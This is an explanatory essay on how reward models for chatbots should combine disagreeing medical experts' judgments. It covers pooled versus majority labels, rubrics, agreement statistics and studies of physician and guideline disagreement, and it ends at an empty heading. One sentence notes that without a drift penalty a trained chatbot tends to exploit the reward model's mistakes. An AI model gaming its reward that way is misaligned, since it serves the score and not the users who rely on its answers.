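# When domain experts disagree, whose judgment should a reward model learn from?

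## How expert judgments become a reward, and what experts are asked to supply

AI developers train a reward model on human judgments so that it can score another model's outputs. A chatbot, for example, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Almost anyone can judge answers about gift ideas, but doctors have to judge answers about heart medication, and they often disagree, as do the guidelines their professional bodies publish. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for turning disagreement into a score. Medicine is a good field for comparing possible rules because researchers have long measured how doctors differ and can sometimes check what later happened to the patients.

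Suppose a patient who has an irregular heartbeat and once had a serious bleed asks a chatbot whether to take a blood thinner. Nine doctors compare two answers. Five prefer answer A, which recommends the drug, and four prefer answer B, which advises against it.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). First, developers fine-tune a language model on answers that people wrote. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, which are called preference data. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The second stage uses comparisons because most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal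 one.

The reward model is often itself a language model with a new last layer. Its builders remove the part that predicts the next word and put in a part that returns one number, r, for a given question and answer. Nobody ever observes r. What developers observe is who preferred what, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

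Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each record adds a loss of −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser), which is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser and large when the loser scores higher.

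The size of the gap matters as well as its sign, because in the last stage the chatbot is trained to maximize its expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. (Without the penalty, it tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.) The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β set to 1, a gap of 0.22 raises the odds of giving A over B by a factor of 1.25, and a gap of 3 raises them by a factor of 20. A reward model that overstates how sure the doctors were will therefore produce a chatbot that almost never gives the answer four of them preferred.

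### What a five-to-four split does

Developers can record the panel's choices in two ways. The standard one, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), is to take a majority vote and keep a single record that A beat B. The alternative is to pool the labels, keeping each doctor's choice as a separate training record.

With pooled labels, and d for the gap r_A − r_B, the loss is

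L(d) = −5 ln σ(d) − 4 ln σ(−d)

The five records that favor A push d up, and the other four push it down. The two effects balance when σ(d) = 5/9, so d = ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22. The reward model then predicts a 56 percent probability that the next doctor will prefer A, which matches the panel's split. With a 6–3 split, d would be 0.69, and with an 8–1 split it would be 2.08.

With the majority label, the loss is −ln σ(d), which keeps falling as the gap d widens. It is 0.59 at a gap of 0.22, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.002 at a gap of 6. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) state more generally in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that if one answer always beats the other, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap. A 9–0 panel would have left the same record as this 5–4 one, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases.

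One record can also preserve the split, as nine do, if it stores 5/9 as the target instead of a winner. Machine-learning researchers call this target a soft label. The loss has its minimum at the same gap as with nine records. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators disagree systematically, the distribution of their labels is a much better training target than any one annotator's vote.

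In practice, something always stops the gap from growing. Developers often train reward models for only about one pass over the data, because loss on new comparisons can rise after that. They can also penalize large gaps or use label smoothing, which replaces "A won" with something like "A won with probability 0.9" and so limits the gap to ln 9, or about 2.2. In the *GRAM* (2025) experiments, a variant of smoothing that works as an extra penalty in Bradley–Terry training raised reward models' accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points. These methods curb overconfidence but don't recover the lost information, since a smoothed majority label limits the gap to the same value for a 5–4 panel as for a unanimous one.

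Pooling requires several experts to judge the same pair, but preference datasets often hold only one judgment per pair, or at most a few, as Fisch and colleagues point out. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how relying on a single judgment can go wrong, using three answers with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first answer with the second a thousand times, but with the third only once. That one comparison has a 27 percent chance of favoring the third answer, and if it does, the fitted scores put the third answer infinitely far above the first. Adding a second doctor's judgment would often fail to reveal disagreement. Of the 36 ways to pick two doctors from the panel of nine, 16 give two who agree, so the record would look unanimous 44 percent of the time. In 6 of the 36, it would be unanimous for B.

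A real network also shares its parameters across thousands of pairs, so training pulls toward ln(5/4) but may not settle there. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on two general-purpose preference datasets, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label pooled. Pooling made the models less confident overall. On one dataset, for pairs where annotators agreed, the average predicted probability of the preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But the models still favored one answer about as strongly on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs that did not. Pooled labels therefore seem necessary for preserving disagreement in the reward, but they may well not be sufficient.

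### Rubrics

The other common route from expert to reward goes through a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give as one reason for its spread that a single learned score is opaque: nobody can easily see why an answer got a high or a low one. With a rubric the reward can be as simple as the weighted share of criteria met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

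r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the weight of that criterion. They give an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. For the patient with the irregular heartbeat, an essential criterion might be that the answer explains the risk of stroke, an important one that it asks about the earlier bleed, and an optional one that it avoids jargon. An answer that explains the stroke risk in plain words and never mentions the bleed gets 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

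An AI judge usually does the marking, so experts contribute earlier, through the criteria or the reference answers behind them. Gunjal and colleagues tested how much this contribution matters. They trained a small model in several ways and graded it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9 percent when its reward came from an AI judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10, and 32.0 percent when the judge used a rubric that another AI had written without help. The score was 35.9 percent when that AI had worked from reference answers, and 34.8 percent with the physicians' own rubrics. Most of the gain came from using a rubric at all, and expert knowledge added a few points.

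A rubric moves disagreement to how much each criterion should count and whether an answer meets it. If five doctors think the question about bleeding is essential and four think it is optional, somebody still has to set its weight. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians on whether answers met criteria and found a split in 22.5 percent of cases, although most cases had only two graders.

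### Measuring agreement

A bare percentage of agreement is hard to interpret, because people who guess will also agree some of the time. As McHugh explains in a guide to the subject, the statistician Jacob Cohen designed the measure called kappa to deal with this. It is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement that the researchers observed and p_e the agreement that chance alone would give. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Borgohain and Mariathas supply a handy example. They had three AI models sort rubric criteria by type, and the models agreed 80 percent of the time. Since most criteria were of one type, chance would already have given 65 percent. Kappa was (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.43.

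Kappa can be lower than that in the disputed parts of medicine. In the field trials for the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa for major depression was 0.28. The two preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied had values of 0.27 and 0.39 on a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight.

Comparing kappas across studies takes some care, because kappa depends on how often each rater picks each answer as well as how often the raters agree. Suppose two doctors agree on 70 of 100 pairs of answers. If each picks answer A half the time, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.40. If each picks A 80 percent of the time, chance agreement rises to 68 percent and kappa falls to 0.06. Because kappa measures only agreement, doctors who had all learned the same mistake would still have a very high one.

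### Three jobs an annotator can have

Whether a 5–4 split is a problem depends on the doctors' role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, the people who supply the labels, and argues that developers often mix them up.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who have no time to judge every case themselves. A designer who thinks an annotator got a case wrong therefore has no reason not to overrule them. Annotators largely played this role in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened out most annotators who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

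Designers can treat a judgment as evidence about something they do not know, either about the world, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what some community believes or prefers. They can also treat it as authoritative because of who made it. The annotators then act as a kind of small legislature, and their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it mistaken.

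The role affects every later choice, as this summary of Coyne's recommendations shows:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to combine a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Designers' own labels, or agreement among annotators | Usually a single winner |
| Evidence about a fact | People with expertise in the field | Agreement among annotators | Usually a single winner |
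| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of those views | Not by agreement | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is the usual starting point |

Coyne classifies judgments about medication dosage as evidence about a fact, since an objective answer exists and the designers are no better placed than the annotators to know it. That seems right, and it explains why anyone would pay doctors for labels. It also means that doctors have no special claim to authority in this sense, because they know more than other people about drugs but are not a representative sample of the patients who take them.

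### Facts and values in one vote

But a single click can reflect several kinds of judgment. One doctor on the panel may prefer A because they believe the drug prevents more strokes than it causes bleeds in patients like this one, which is a factual claim that a good trial could refute. Another doctor may accept the same numbers and prefer B because they consider a second bleed worse than a stroke. No trial will settle that, and the patient arguably has more say in it than any doctor. A third may simply think A is better written.

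Data from real clinicians suggest that the mixture is common. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let clinicians put their own questions to two chatbots at a time and pick the better answer, then ranked the chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model. Only 153 of the 1,571 choices came with a written reason. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Rubrics are mixed too. The sorting exercise of Borgohain and Mariathas classed about 70 percent of the HealthBench criteria as normative, meaning that they call for a judgment of what is appropriate instead of a check of fact or procedure. The individual AI models that did the sorting gave figures from 71 to 91 percent, so the exact share is uncertain.

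This affects the choice between pooled and majority labels. If the question is how doctors weigh strokes against bleeds, the 56 percent is the finding, and a majority label discards it. If the question is whether the drug prevents strokes, 56 percent is only the share of doctors who chose A, and the probability that A is correct could be much higher or lower. Coyne accepts a single winner for factual questions because majorities of competent judges tend to be right. But choosing the likelier answer is a separate step from deciding how confident to be in it, and a majority label does both. Under Bradley–Terry training, a single winner makes the reward gap between the two answers grow until something stops it, and a five-to-four vote is weak grounds for near-certainty.

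Coyne proposes splitting the task and using a different procedure for each part. For the panel, that would mean asking the doctors which answer is more accurate, and separately asking them, or perhaps other people, which answer balances the risks better. The factual question would still need a rule for cases where the experts disagree.

### The rules to compare

The simplest rule is to count each expert's vote equally, whether the result is a majority label or a pooled one. This rule has mathematical guarantees under conditions that real panels may not meet.

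A second rule gives some experts more weight. If two of the four doctors who prefer B are heart-rhythm specialists and each counts twice, B wins by six to five. Weights can follow rank, experience or specialization (seniority weighting), or a record of right answers on questions where the truth is known (accuracy weighting). Without such a record, statisticians can estimate reliability from patterns of agreement among the experts (inferred reliability). Liu and colleagues describe one way to build weights into the reward model, which is to give each expert a reliability number b and change the formula to σ(b(r_A − r_B)). An expert with b = 0 chooses at random, and the higher b is, the more closely that expert's choices follow the underlying scores.

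The third rule, evidence grading, ranks views by the strength of the studies behind them, regardless of who holds them. If a large randomized trial supports B and only habit supports A, the rule favors B even if more experts prefer A. GRADE is the most widely used formal system for grading evidence in medicine.

All three are easiest to test on questions whose answers eventually become known. Testing is harder in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. A bad rule could go unnoticed there for a long time, because no later outcome would show that it was wrong.

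## Field studies of how doctors and guidelines disagree

Researchers have long studied disagreement among doctors by comparing how often they operate in different places. If children in one town have their tonsils removed five times as often as children in another, and both groups are about equally healthy, the doctors in the two towns probably disagree about who needs surgery.

### Counting operations

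The founding study in this field is the British physician J. Alison Glover's 1938 comparison of tonsillectomy rates among schoolchildren in England and Wales. Out of every 100 children, 5.7 had their tonsils out in Blyth, 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge, according to figures reproduced in *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care* (Goodman, 2019). Rates varied about tenfold across all local authorities and did not follow poverty or other likely signs of need. Glover concluded that the variation "defies any explanation, save that of variation in medical opinion". The national total, which rose from 42,004 operations in 1919 to 110,239 in 1931 and fell to 73,259 by 1934, is just as hard to explain by need.

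*Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* recounts a 1930s study of 1,000 New York schoolchildren aged about 11, 61 percent of whom had already had their tonsils removed. School doctors examined the rest and advised surgery for 45 percent. Other doctors then examined the children the first group had passed as healthy and advised surgery for 46 percent of them. In a third round, the figure was 44 percent. That left only 65 of the 1,000 children who had neither lost their tonsils nor been advised to have them removed. The rate barely changed, even though each round excluded the children whom earlier doctors had picked for surgery. The doctors seem to have picked roughly the worse half of whatever group they examined. An annotator who worked this way would rate the same chatbot answer differently depending on the other answers in the batch.

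Giving senior doctors more weight would not have helped in the British dispute over tonsillectomy, because a panel weighted by rank would probably have voted for more surgery. Dwyer-Hemmings (2018), in *‘A Wicked Operation’?*, describes elite surgeons who promoted the operation on the theory that infected tonsils spread disease around the body, while younger surgeons with smaller practices resisted it. Doctors often earned a fee for each operation. In the 1940s, epidemiologists linked tonsillectomy to a severe form of polio, but the leading throat surgeons trusted their own experience more than the statistics and did not accept that the operation was the cause.

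Glover's comparison became a general method in Vermont. For *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (1973), the epidemiologist John Wennberg and the statistician Alan Gittelsohn assigned each town to the hospital most of its residents used, which gave 13 areas. They counted operations by where patients lived, regardless of where they had surgery. Age-adjusted tonsillectomy rates ranged from 13 to 151 per 10,000 residents. Wennberg and Gittelsohn took such differences as a sign of considerable uncertainty about what works. By 1984, Wennberg was arguing that the range of variation reflects how much uncertainty exists within the profession ("Modus Operandi," *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*).

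An international comparison supports that reading. McPherson, Wennberg and colleagues (1982), in *Small-Area Variations in the Use of Common Surgical Procedures*, compared the use of seven operations in New England, England and Norway. Americans had more surgery, but much the same operations varied most from place to place in all three countries. Tonsillectomy and hysterectomy varied a lot, while hernia repair and appendectomy varied less. The three health systems paid doctors in very different ways, so the pattern probably partly reflects how clear the grounds for each operation were.

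Doctors could also change their minds once they saw their own surgery rates. According to *Quality Care, Affordable Care*, surgeons in one high-rate Vermont town were surprised to learn how much they operated. They agreed to seek second opinions, and the tonsillectomy rate fell by two-thirds over five years. Anyone collecting labels from those surgeons would have got different answers before and after this change.

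Recent studies still find large gaps between areas. In northern New England between 2007 and 2010, Goodman reports rates from 0.26 to 1.10 tonsillectomies per 100 children, a fourfold range. *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* cites a 2015 Australian government report that found a 6.5-fold range. These ratios compare the two most extreme areas, so they exaggerate the typical difference. In the New England data, the area at the 75th percentile had a rate only 1.48 times that of the area at the 25th. The rates also don't show which area is right, because the high one may be operating needlessly or the low one may be leaving sick children untreated.

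### Variation that ought to exist

Some variation in care is good because patients differ. Wennberg calls variation unwarranted when neither illness nor patients' preferences explain it, and argues in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* (2011) that much of the variation between American regions is unwarranted. Researchers dispute how much. In *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (2016), Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams followed older Americans who moved between regions, and attributed 40 to 50 percent of the regional differences in care use to patients' health and preferences.

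Cook, Pencille and colleagues (2018), in *Practice variation and practice guidelines*, surveyed 250 clinicians at the Mayo Clinic and two community sites. Asked what drives variation between clinicians, they rated style and experience highest and patients' preferences lower, but 64 percent agreed that relevant differences between clinical situations justify most of the variation.

There were good reasons for much of the variation in care among British clinics for long covid, the symptoms that can persist after a COVID-19 infection. For *What is quality in long covid care?*, Greenhalgh, Darbyshire and colleagues (2024) worked with ten clinics that were trying to standardize their care. The clinics converged on some topics. The researchers could usually explain the remaining differences, which often arose because many patients had other illnesses that a general standard did not fit. When the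 project began, no large randomized trial of any treatment for long covid had appeared, so staff had to reason from individual cases.

Wennberg sorts care into three categories, which have different consequences for anyone collecting labels. One is effective care, whose benefits far outweigh its risks. Every patient who needs it should get it, so variation generally means that some are going without. If doctors disagree about effective care, some of them are wrong, and a good rule for combining their votes could identify the right answer.

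Supply-sensitive care includes decisions about how often to see a patient again, whether to admit them and how long to keep them in intensive care. Evidence on these questions is usually limited, and doctors tend to use the capacity around them, so regions with more beds fill more beds. Goodman reports that Texas regions differed in how many days newborns spent in special care, even after adjustment for the babies' health. If every region had treated babies born slightly early as Houston did, the state would have used 14,852 fewer special-care days a year. This doesn't prove that Houston had the right rate or that spare beds caused the difference. But a doctor's sense of when admission is normal may well come partly from the hospital where they work, and a reward model trained on that doctor's preferences would learn it too.

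Preference-sensitive care means choosing between reasonable options with different drawbacks, such as removing a breast or only the tumor in early breast cancer. The patient's values should decide, so no way of weighting doctors gives the right label. The patient from the previous section, who has an irregular heartbeat and once had a serious bleed, is a plausible example. Suppose that 70 percent of well-informed patients like this one would take the blood thinner and 30 percent would refuse it. A chatbot that always recommends the drug suits 70 percent of them. One that recommends it as often as the panel did, five times in nine, suits only 52 percent, because it matches patients to answers at random. Giving the heart specialists extra votes changes how often the chatbot recommends the drug, but under any weighting it suits between 30 and 70 percent of patients. A chatbot could do far better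 by explaining both risks and asking which one the patient fears more, but neither answer A nor answer B does that.

Doctors can't simply vote on their patients' behalf, because they may not know what patients want. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites a study in which doctors believed that 71 percent of breast cancer patients considered keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7 percent of the patients did.

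### The same slide and the same patient

Regional treatment rates reflect supply, money and patients' wishes as well as doctors' judgments. To isolate judgment, researchers have to give different doctors the same case.

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore et al., 2015) measured how often practicing pathologists agreed with an expert reference diagnosis. The study used 240 breast biopsy cases, with one glass slide for each. Three expert pathologists independently read every slide and then agreed on a reference diagnosis. Another 115 practicing pathologists from eight US states each read 60 of the slides. Of their 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3 percent matched the reference.

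Agreement with the panel was much lower on hard cases than on easy ones. It was 96 percent for invasive cancer, 87 percent for harmless tissue and 84 percent for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), but only 48 percent for atypia, an in-between category of unusual cells that raise the risk of later cancer. Pathologists chose a less serious diagnosis than the panel in 35 percent of readings of atypia slides and a more serious one in 17 percent. Since average agreement on atypia was below half, most pathologists must have disagreed with the panel on some of those slides, and a majority vote would have overruled the panel on them.

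It is hard to say whether that would have been a mistake, because the reference was a consensus of three people who had agreed unanimously on only 75 percent of the cases before discussing them. The study measured how closely ordinary pathologists match experts and did not follow the women to see who developed cancer. Pathologists who read few breast biopsies each week disagreed with the panel more often, which is some reason to give more weight to experienced pathologists' judgments, but only if the panel was right.

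Psychiatrists diagnose largely from interviews, without a slide to examine. In the DSM-5 field trials, which Regier and colleagues reported in 2013, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient, between four hours and two weeks apart, at clinics in the United States and Canada. Kappa was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, which includes dementia, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia. It was much lower for major depression (0.28, as already mentioned) and generalized anxiety disorder (0.20).

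With a kappa of 0.28, if each clinician diagnoses depression in 30 percent of patients, a second clinician confirms the first one's diagnosis only about half the time. Some of the disagreement may have come from the patients, who could feel different or tell their story differently the second time. The clinicians also interviewed as they would in ordinary practice, without the fixed list of questions that researchers often use to raise agreement. The figure is therefore a fair guide to the agreement a developer would get by asking working clinicians for labels, but not to what careful diagnosis can achieve.

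### Three answers about mammograms

Professional bodies write guidelines partly to reduce such differences, and 94 percent of the clinicians surveyed by Cook and colleagues said they depend on them. But guidelines also conflict with one another, so a developer who takes labels from them instead of from individual doctors can still get labels that disagree.

Three American bodies have published different advice on mammograms for women at average risk of breast cancer. The American Cancer Society issued its recommendations in 2015. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, issued its own in 2019, and the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts, did so in 2024.

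| Age | Task Force | Cancer Society | College of Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–44 | Every two years | Yearly if the woman wishes | Discuss it; for most women harms outweigh benefits |
| 45–49 | Every two years | Every year | Discuss it; for most women harms outweigh benefits |
| 50–54 | Every two years | Every year | Every two years |
| 55–74 | Every two years | Every two years, or yearly if the woman wishes | Every two years |
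| 75 and over | No recommendation | Continue while in good health and likely to live ten more years | Stop |

The disagreement about women in their forties is largely about values. Pooled trial results suggest that ten years of screening prevents about 3 deaths per 10,000 women in their forties, compared with 8 for women in their fifties and 21 for women in their sixties. Screening also leads to false alarms, unnecessary biopsies and the treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble. The College judged that these harms outweighed the benefits for most women in their forties. That conclusion doesn't follow from the trial results alone, because it depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one death.

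Until 2024, the Task Force itself had left the decision to individual women in their forties. It then recommended starting at 40, based on new evidence that breast cancer rates were rising in that age group and on its choice to use computer models of screening, rather than on a new trial of starting at 40. The models estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent a little over one more death per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening, with a larger gain for Black women. A reader who distrusts such models has less reason to follow the Task Force's recommendation.

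The Cancer Society arrived at 45 mainly by examining risk in five-year age bands instead of ten-year ones. The chance of a breast cancer diagnosis within five years was about 0.6 percent for women aged 40 to 44, 0.9 percent at 45 to 49 and 1.1 percent at 50 to 54, so women in their late forties were closer in risk to women in their early fifties than to women in their early forties.

The disagreement over how often to screen also reflects a difference in method, since the trials had not settled the question. The Cancer Society relied on an observational study it had commissioned, in which premenopausal women screened every two years more often had large or advanced tumors than those screened yearly. The Task Force gave more weight to models in which yearly screening adds many false alarms for a modest gain.

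The trials had not enrolled women aged 75 and over, so all three bodies lacked trial evidence for that group. The Task Force declined to make a recommendation without it. The Cancer Society assumed that the benefit continues in healthy women, while the College assumed that the benefit no longer justifies the harm at that age.

If a developer counts each body as one vote, screening a woman of 47 wins by two to one, although the two in favor disagree about how often to screen. These votes are not independent. The College appraised existing guidelines, including the Cancer Society's and an earlier version of the Task Force's, and the studies behind them, rather than carrying out its own full review of the evidence. All three bodies were interpreting many of the same trials, so their agreement on women in their late fifties provides less confirmation than three separate investigations would.

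### Stents or surgery

Cardiologists and surgeons in Europe disagreed about how to treat a narrowed left main coronary artery, which supplies most of the heart muscle. A cardiologist can open the artery with a stent, or a surgeon can bypass it. In 2018 the European Society of Cardiology and the European Association for Cardio-Thoracic Surgery published a joint guideline that gave stents the same top grade as surgery for patients with the simplest disease.

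Much of the argument concerned the EXCEL trial, which compared stents with surgery in 1,905 patients. After five years, 22.0 percent of the stent group and 19.2 percent of the surgery group had died or had a stroke or heart attack, a gap that chance could explain. But 13.0 percent of the stent group had died, compared with 9.9 percent of the surgery group. Critics also objected that the trial's definition of a heart attack around the time of the procedure counted more of them after surgery than a widely used alternative would have. In December 2019, after the BBC reported on unpublished data from the trial, the surgeons' association withdrew its support for the advice on left main disease. Pagano, Home and colleagues (2022) write in *The path for medical associations to sponsor trustworthy guidelines*, which they call an insider's view, that both bodies recalled the guideline.

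Later evidence narrowed the dispute. Sabatine and colleagues (2021) pooled four trials with 4,394 patients and found five-year death rates of 11.2 percent with stents and 10.2 percent with surgery, too close to establish a difference. Heart attacks unrelated to the procedure were clearly more common with stents (6.2 percent against 2.6 percent), as were repeat procedures. The two societies then reviewed their advice together and ranked surgery first and stents one grade below for patients who could safely have either. Patients' values still matter, since some patients will accept a higher risk of a later heart attack to avoid open-chest surgery.

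Weighting experts by seniority would not help in a case like this, because both sides consisted of eminent specialists. A developer who decided that cardiologists, or surgeons, were the relevant experts would largely have chosen the answer. Pagano and colleagues add that the same people often run the trials, write the guidelines and help their societies raise money from industry. They also describe a similar disagreement over how to treat narrowed aortic valves. The specialist societies treated replacement through a catheter as equivalent to surgery, while NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, recommended surgery first based on the same clinical evidence. Of the 21 authors of the European valve guideline, 18 had declared financial ties to companies whose products it covered. That doesn't show that money explains the difference, and NICE also takes cost into account.

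### Same direction, different strength

These conflicts are well known because they were fierce, so they may give an exaggerated picture. Yaacoub, Chamseddine and colleagues (2023) compared guidelines more systematically in *Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging*. Several of these researchers had coordinated the World Health Organization's 2020 advice on when to use chest scans for COVID-19. They collected 89 recommendations on the same topics from 22 other guidelines and checked whether each concerned the same patients, scan and alternative as a WHO recommendation. Forty-four matched at least partly, and 8 of those agreed with the WHO in both direction and strength.

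Only 8 of the 44 (18 percent) fully agreed with the WHO. Another 28 took the same direction and differed only in strength, and the remaining 8 took a different direction. In reward model terms, the guidelines mostly agreed on which answer should score higher but disagreed on by how much.

The figure for strength is uncertain, though, because only one of the 44 recommendations stated its strength outright. Yaacoub and colleagues inferred the rest from wording, counting "should" as strong and "consider" as conditional. Only one recommendation addressed exactly the same question as its WHO counterpart, and some of the others may have differed for good reason because they covered a narrower or broader group of patients. The researchers also tried to find out whether the panels had used different evidence or judged the same evidence differently, but they could not, because the documents did not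 record enough about how the panels had weighed benefits, harms and costs.

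## Studies of experts judging AI answers

Researchers have found plenty of disagreement among doctors marking chatbot answers, even though marking an answer is a narrower task than treating a patient. Every doctor reads the same text and often has a written criterion to apply. Some researchers have tried to find the cause of the disagreement, which might be a strict marker, an unclear question or a doctor who would give the same answer a different mark next week. The cause matters because a rule that deals with one cause may not help with another.

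### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides unwanted variation in judgment into several kinds. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies them to doctors. Level noise is variation in how strict doctors are on average, as when one doctor passes 90 percent of chatbot answers and another passes 60 percent. Pattern noise is variation in how doctors respond to particular cases, so two doctors can be equally strict overall and still fail different answers. Some pattern noise is stable. Dlugos and colleagues imagine a doctor who sends every farmer with chest pain for a heart scan because he once missed a diagnosis in a farmer. The rest of pattern noise is occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue. The same doctor, running late, might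 tell his next patient that the pain is just a muscle strain.

Level noise is the easiest kind to remove. A developer can subtract each doctor's average rating, and the noise cancels out when a doctor compares two answers, because a strict doctor marks both down. The developer can reduce occasion noise by asking the same doctor several times. Neither method removes stable pattern noise. Averaging over many doctors reduces it, but some of it may be expertise. For example, if a heart specialist is the only doctor to notice a dangerous drug combination, the specialist's judgment looks statistically like pattern noise.

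Dlugos and colleagues found level noise in 8 of 14 studies of medical decisions and pattern noise in 7. None of the studies discussed noise by name, so the team had to classify them itself. The counts can't show which kind of noise is larger.

### What divided the HealthBench physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 29,511 cases from HealthBench, each of which paired a chatbot's answer with one of 34 criteria. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time. If they had marked at random at that rate, two physicians would have disagreed on about 35 percent of cases. They actually disagreed on 22.5 percent, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

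To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas scored each mark as 1 or 0 and modeled it as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion, and a remainder.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The variance due to the physician, called level noise, is small. At 0.0043, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so around two-thirds of physicians would pass between 69 and 82 percent of a typical set of answers. Discarding the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points.

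Which doctors a developer hires may still matter, because doctors who are equally lenient can differ in accuracy. Suppose 77 of 100 answers deserve to pass. One doctor passes exactly those 77, and another passes 77 at random and is right about 65 percent of the time. The physician effect would be zero, yet weighting the doctors by accuracy would be very useful. HealthBench can't be used to detect such differences, since its criteria rest on physicians' opinions and it has no independent answer key.

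The analysis is also weak evidence about specialists. Physicians disagreed no less when they marked cases in their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they received. On average, the most common specialty made up only 42 percent of a physician's cases.

They interpret the remaining 81.8 percent of the variance as pattern and occasion noise combined. That seems too high, because their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder includes differences between cases that physicians agree about, as when one answer plainly meets a criterion and another plainly doesn't. A split rate of 22.5 percent implies a variance of about 0.11 among physicians marking the same case, which is roughly 60 percent of the total. About a quarter of the remainder is therefore not disagreement. Their main point still holds, since leniency explains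 only about 4 percent of the disagreement by this calculation.

Nobody can tell how much of the rest is occasion noise, because no physician marked the same case twice, but it could be a lot. Jackson and colleagues (2017), cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, had pathologists reread the same breast biopsies and found that they repeated a diagnosis of atypia only 53 percent of the time.

Another limit is that 94.1 percent of cases had exactly two graders. Almost every split was therefore one against one, which a majority vote cannot resolve. A single split also doesn't show how divided the profession is. Two randomly chosen doctors would split 20 percent of the time if eight-ninths of all doctors would pass the answer, and 49 percent of the time if five-ninths would.

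The most practical finding is that graders disagreed more often when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. The graders split on 28.0 percent of cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, compared with 13.2 percent of cases with no uncertainty, so the odds of a split were 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they split on 13.4 percent, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

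Doctors who disagree about a treatment can still agree on whether an answer mentions that the evidence is unclear. For the patient with the irregular heartbeat, telling the panel how serious the earlier bleed was might resolve more disagreement than adding another heart specialist would. Such details probably wouldn't resolve most disagreements, though, because the tags explained only 3.4 percent of the variation in disagreement. The graders may also have applied different criteria to the different types of prompt, so missing context may not be the whole cause.

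A developer would like to know in advance which answers need more graders. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict when graders would disagree from features such as length and wording. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random disputed case above a random undisputed one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and their best method of this kind scored 0.58.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

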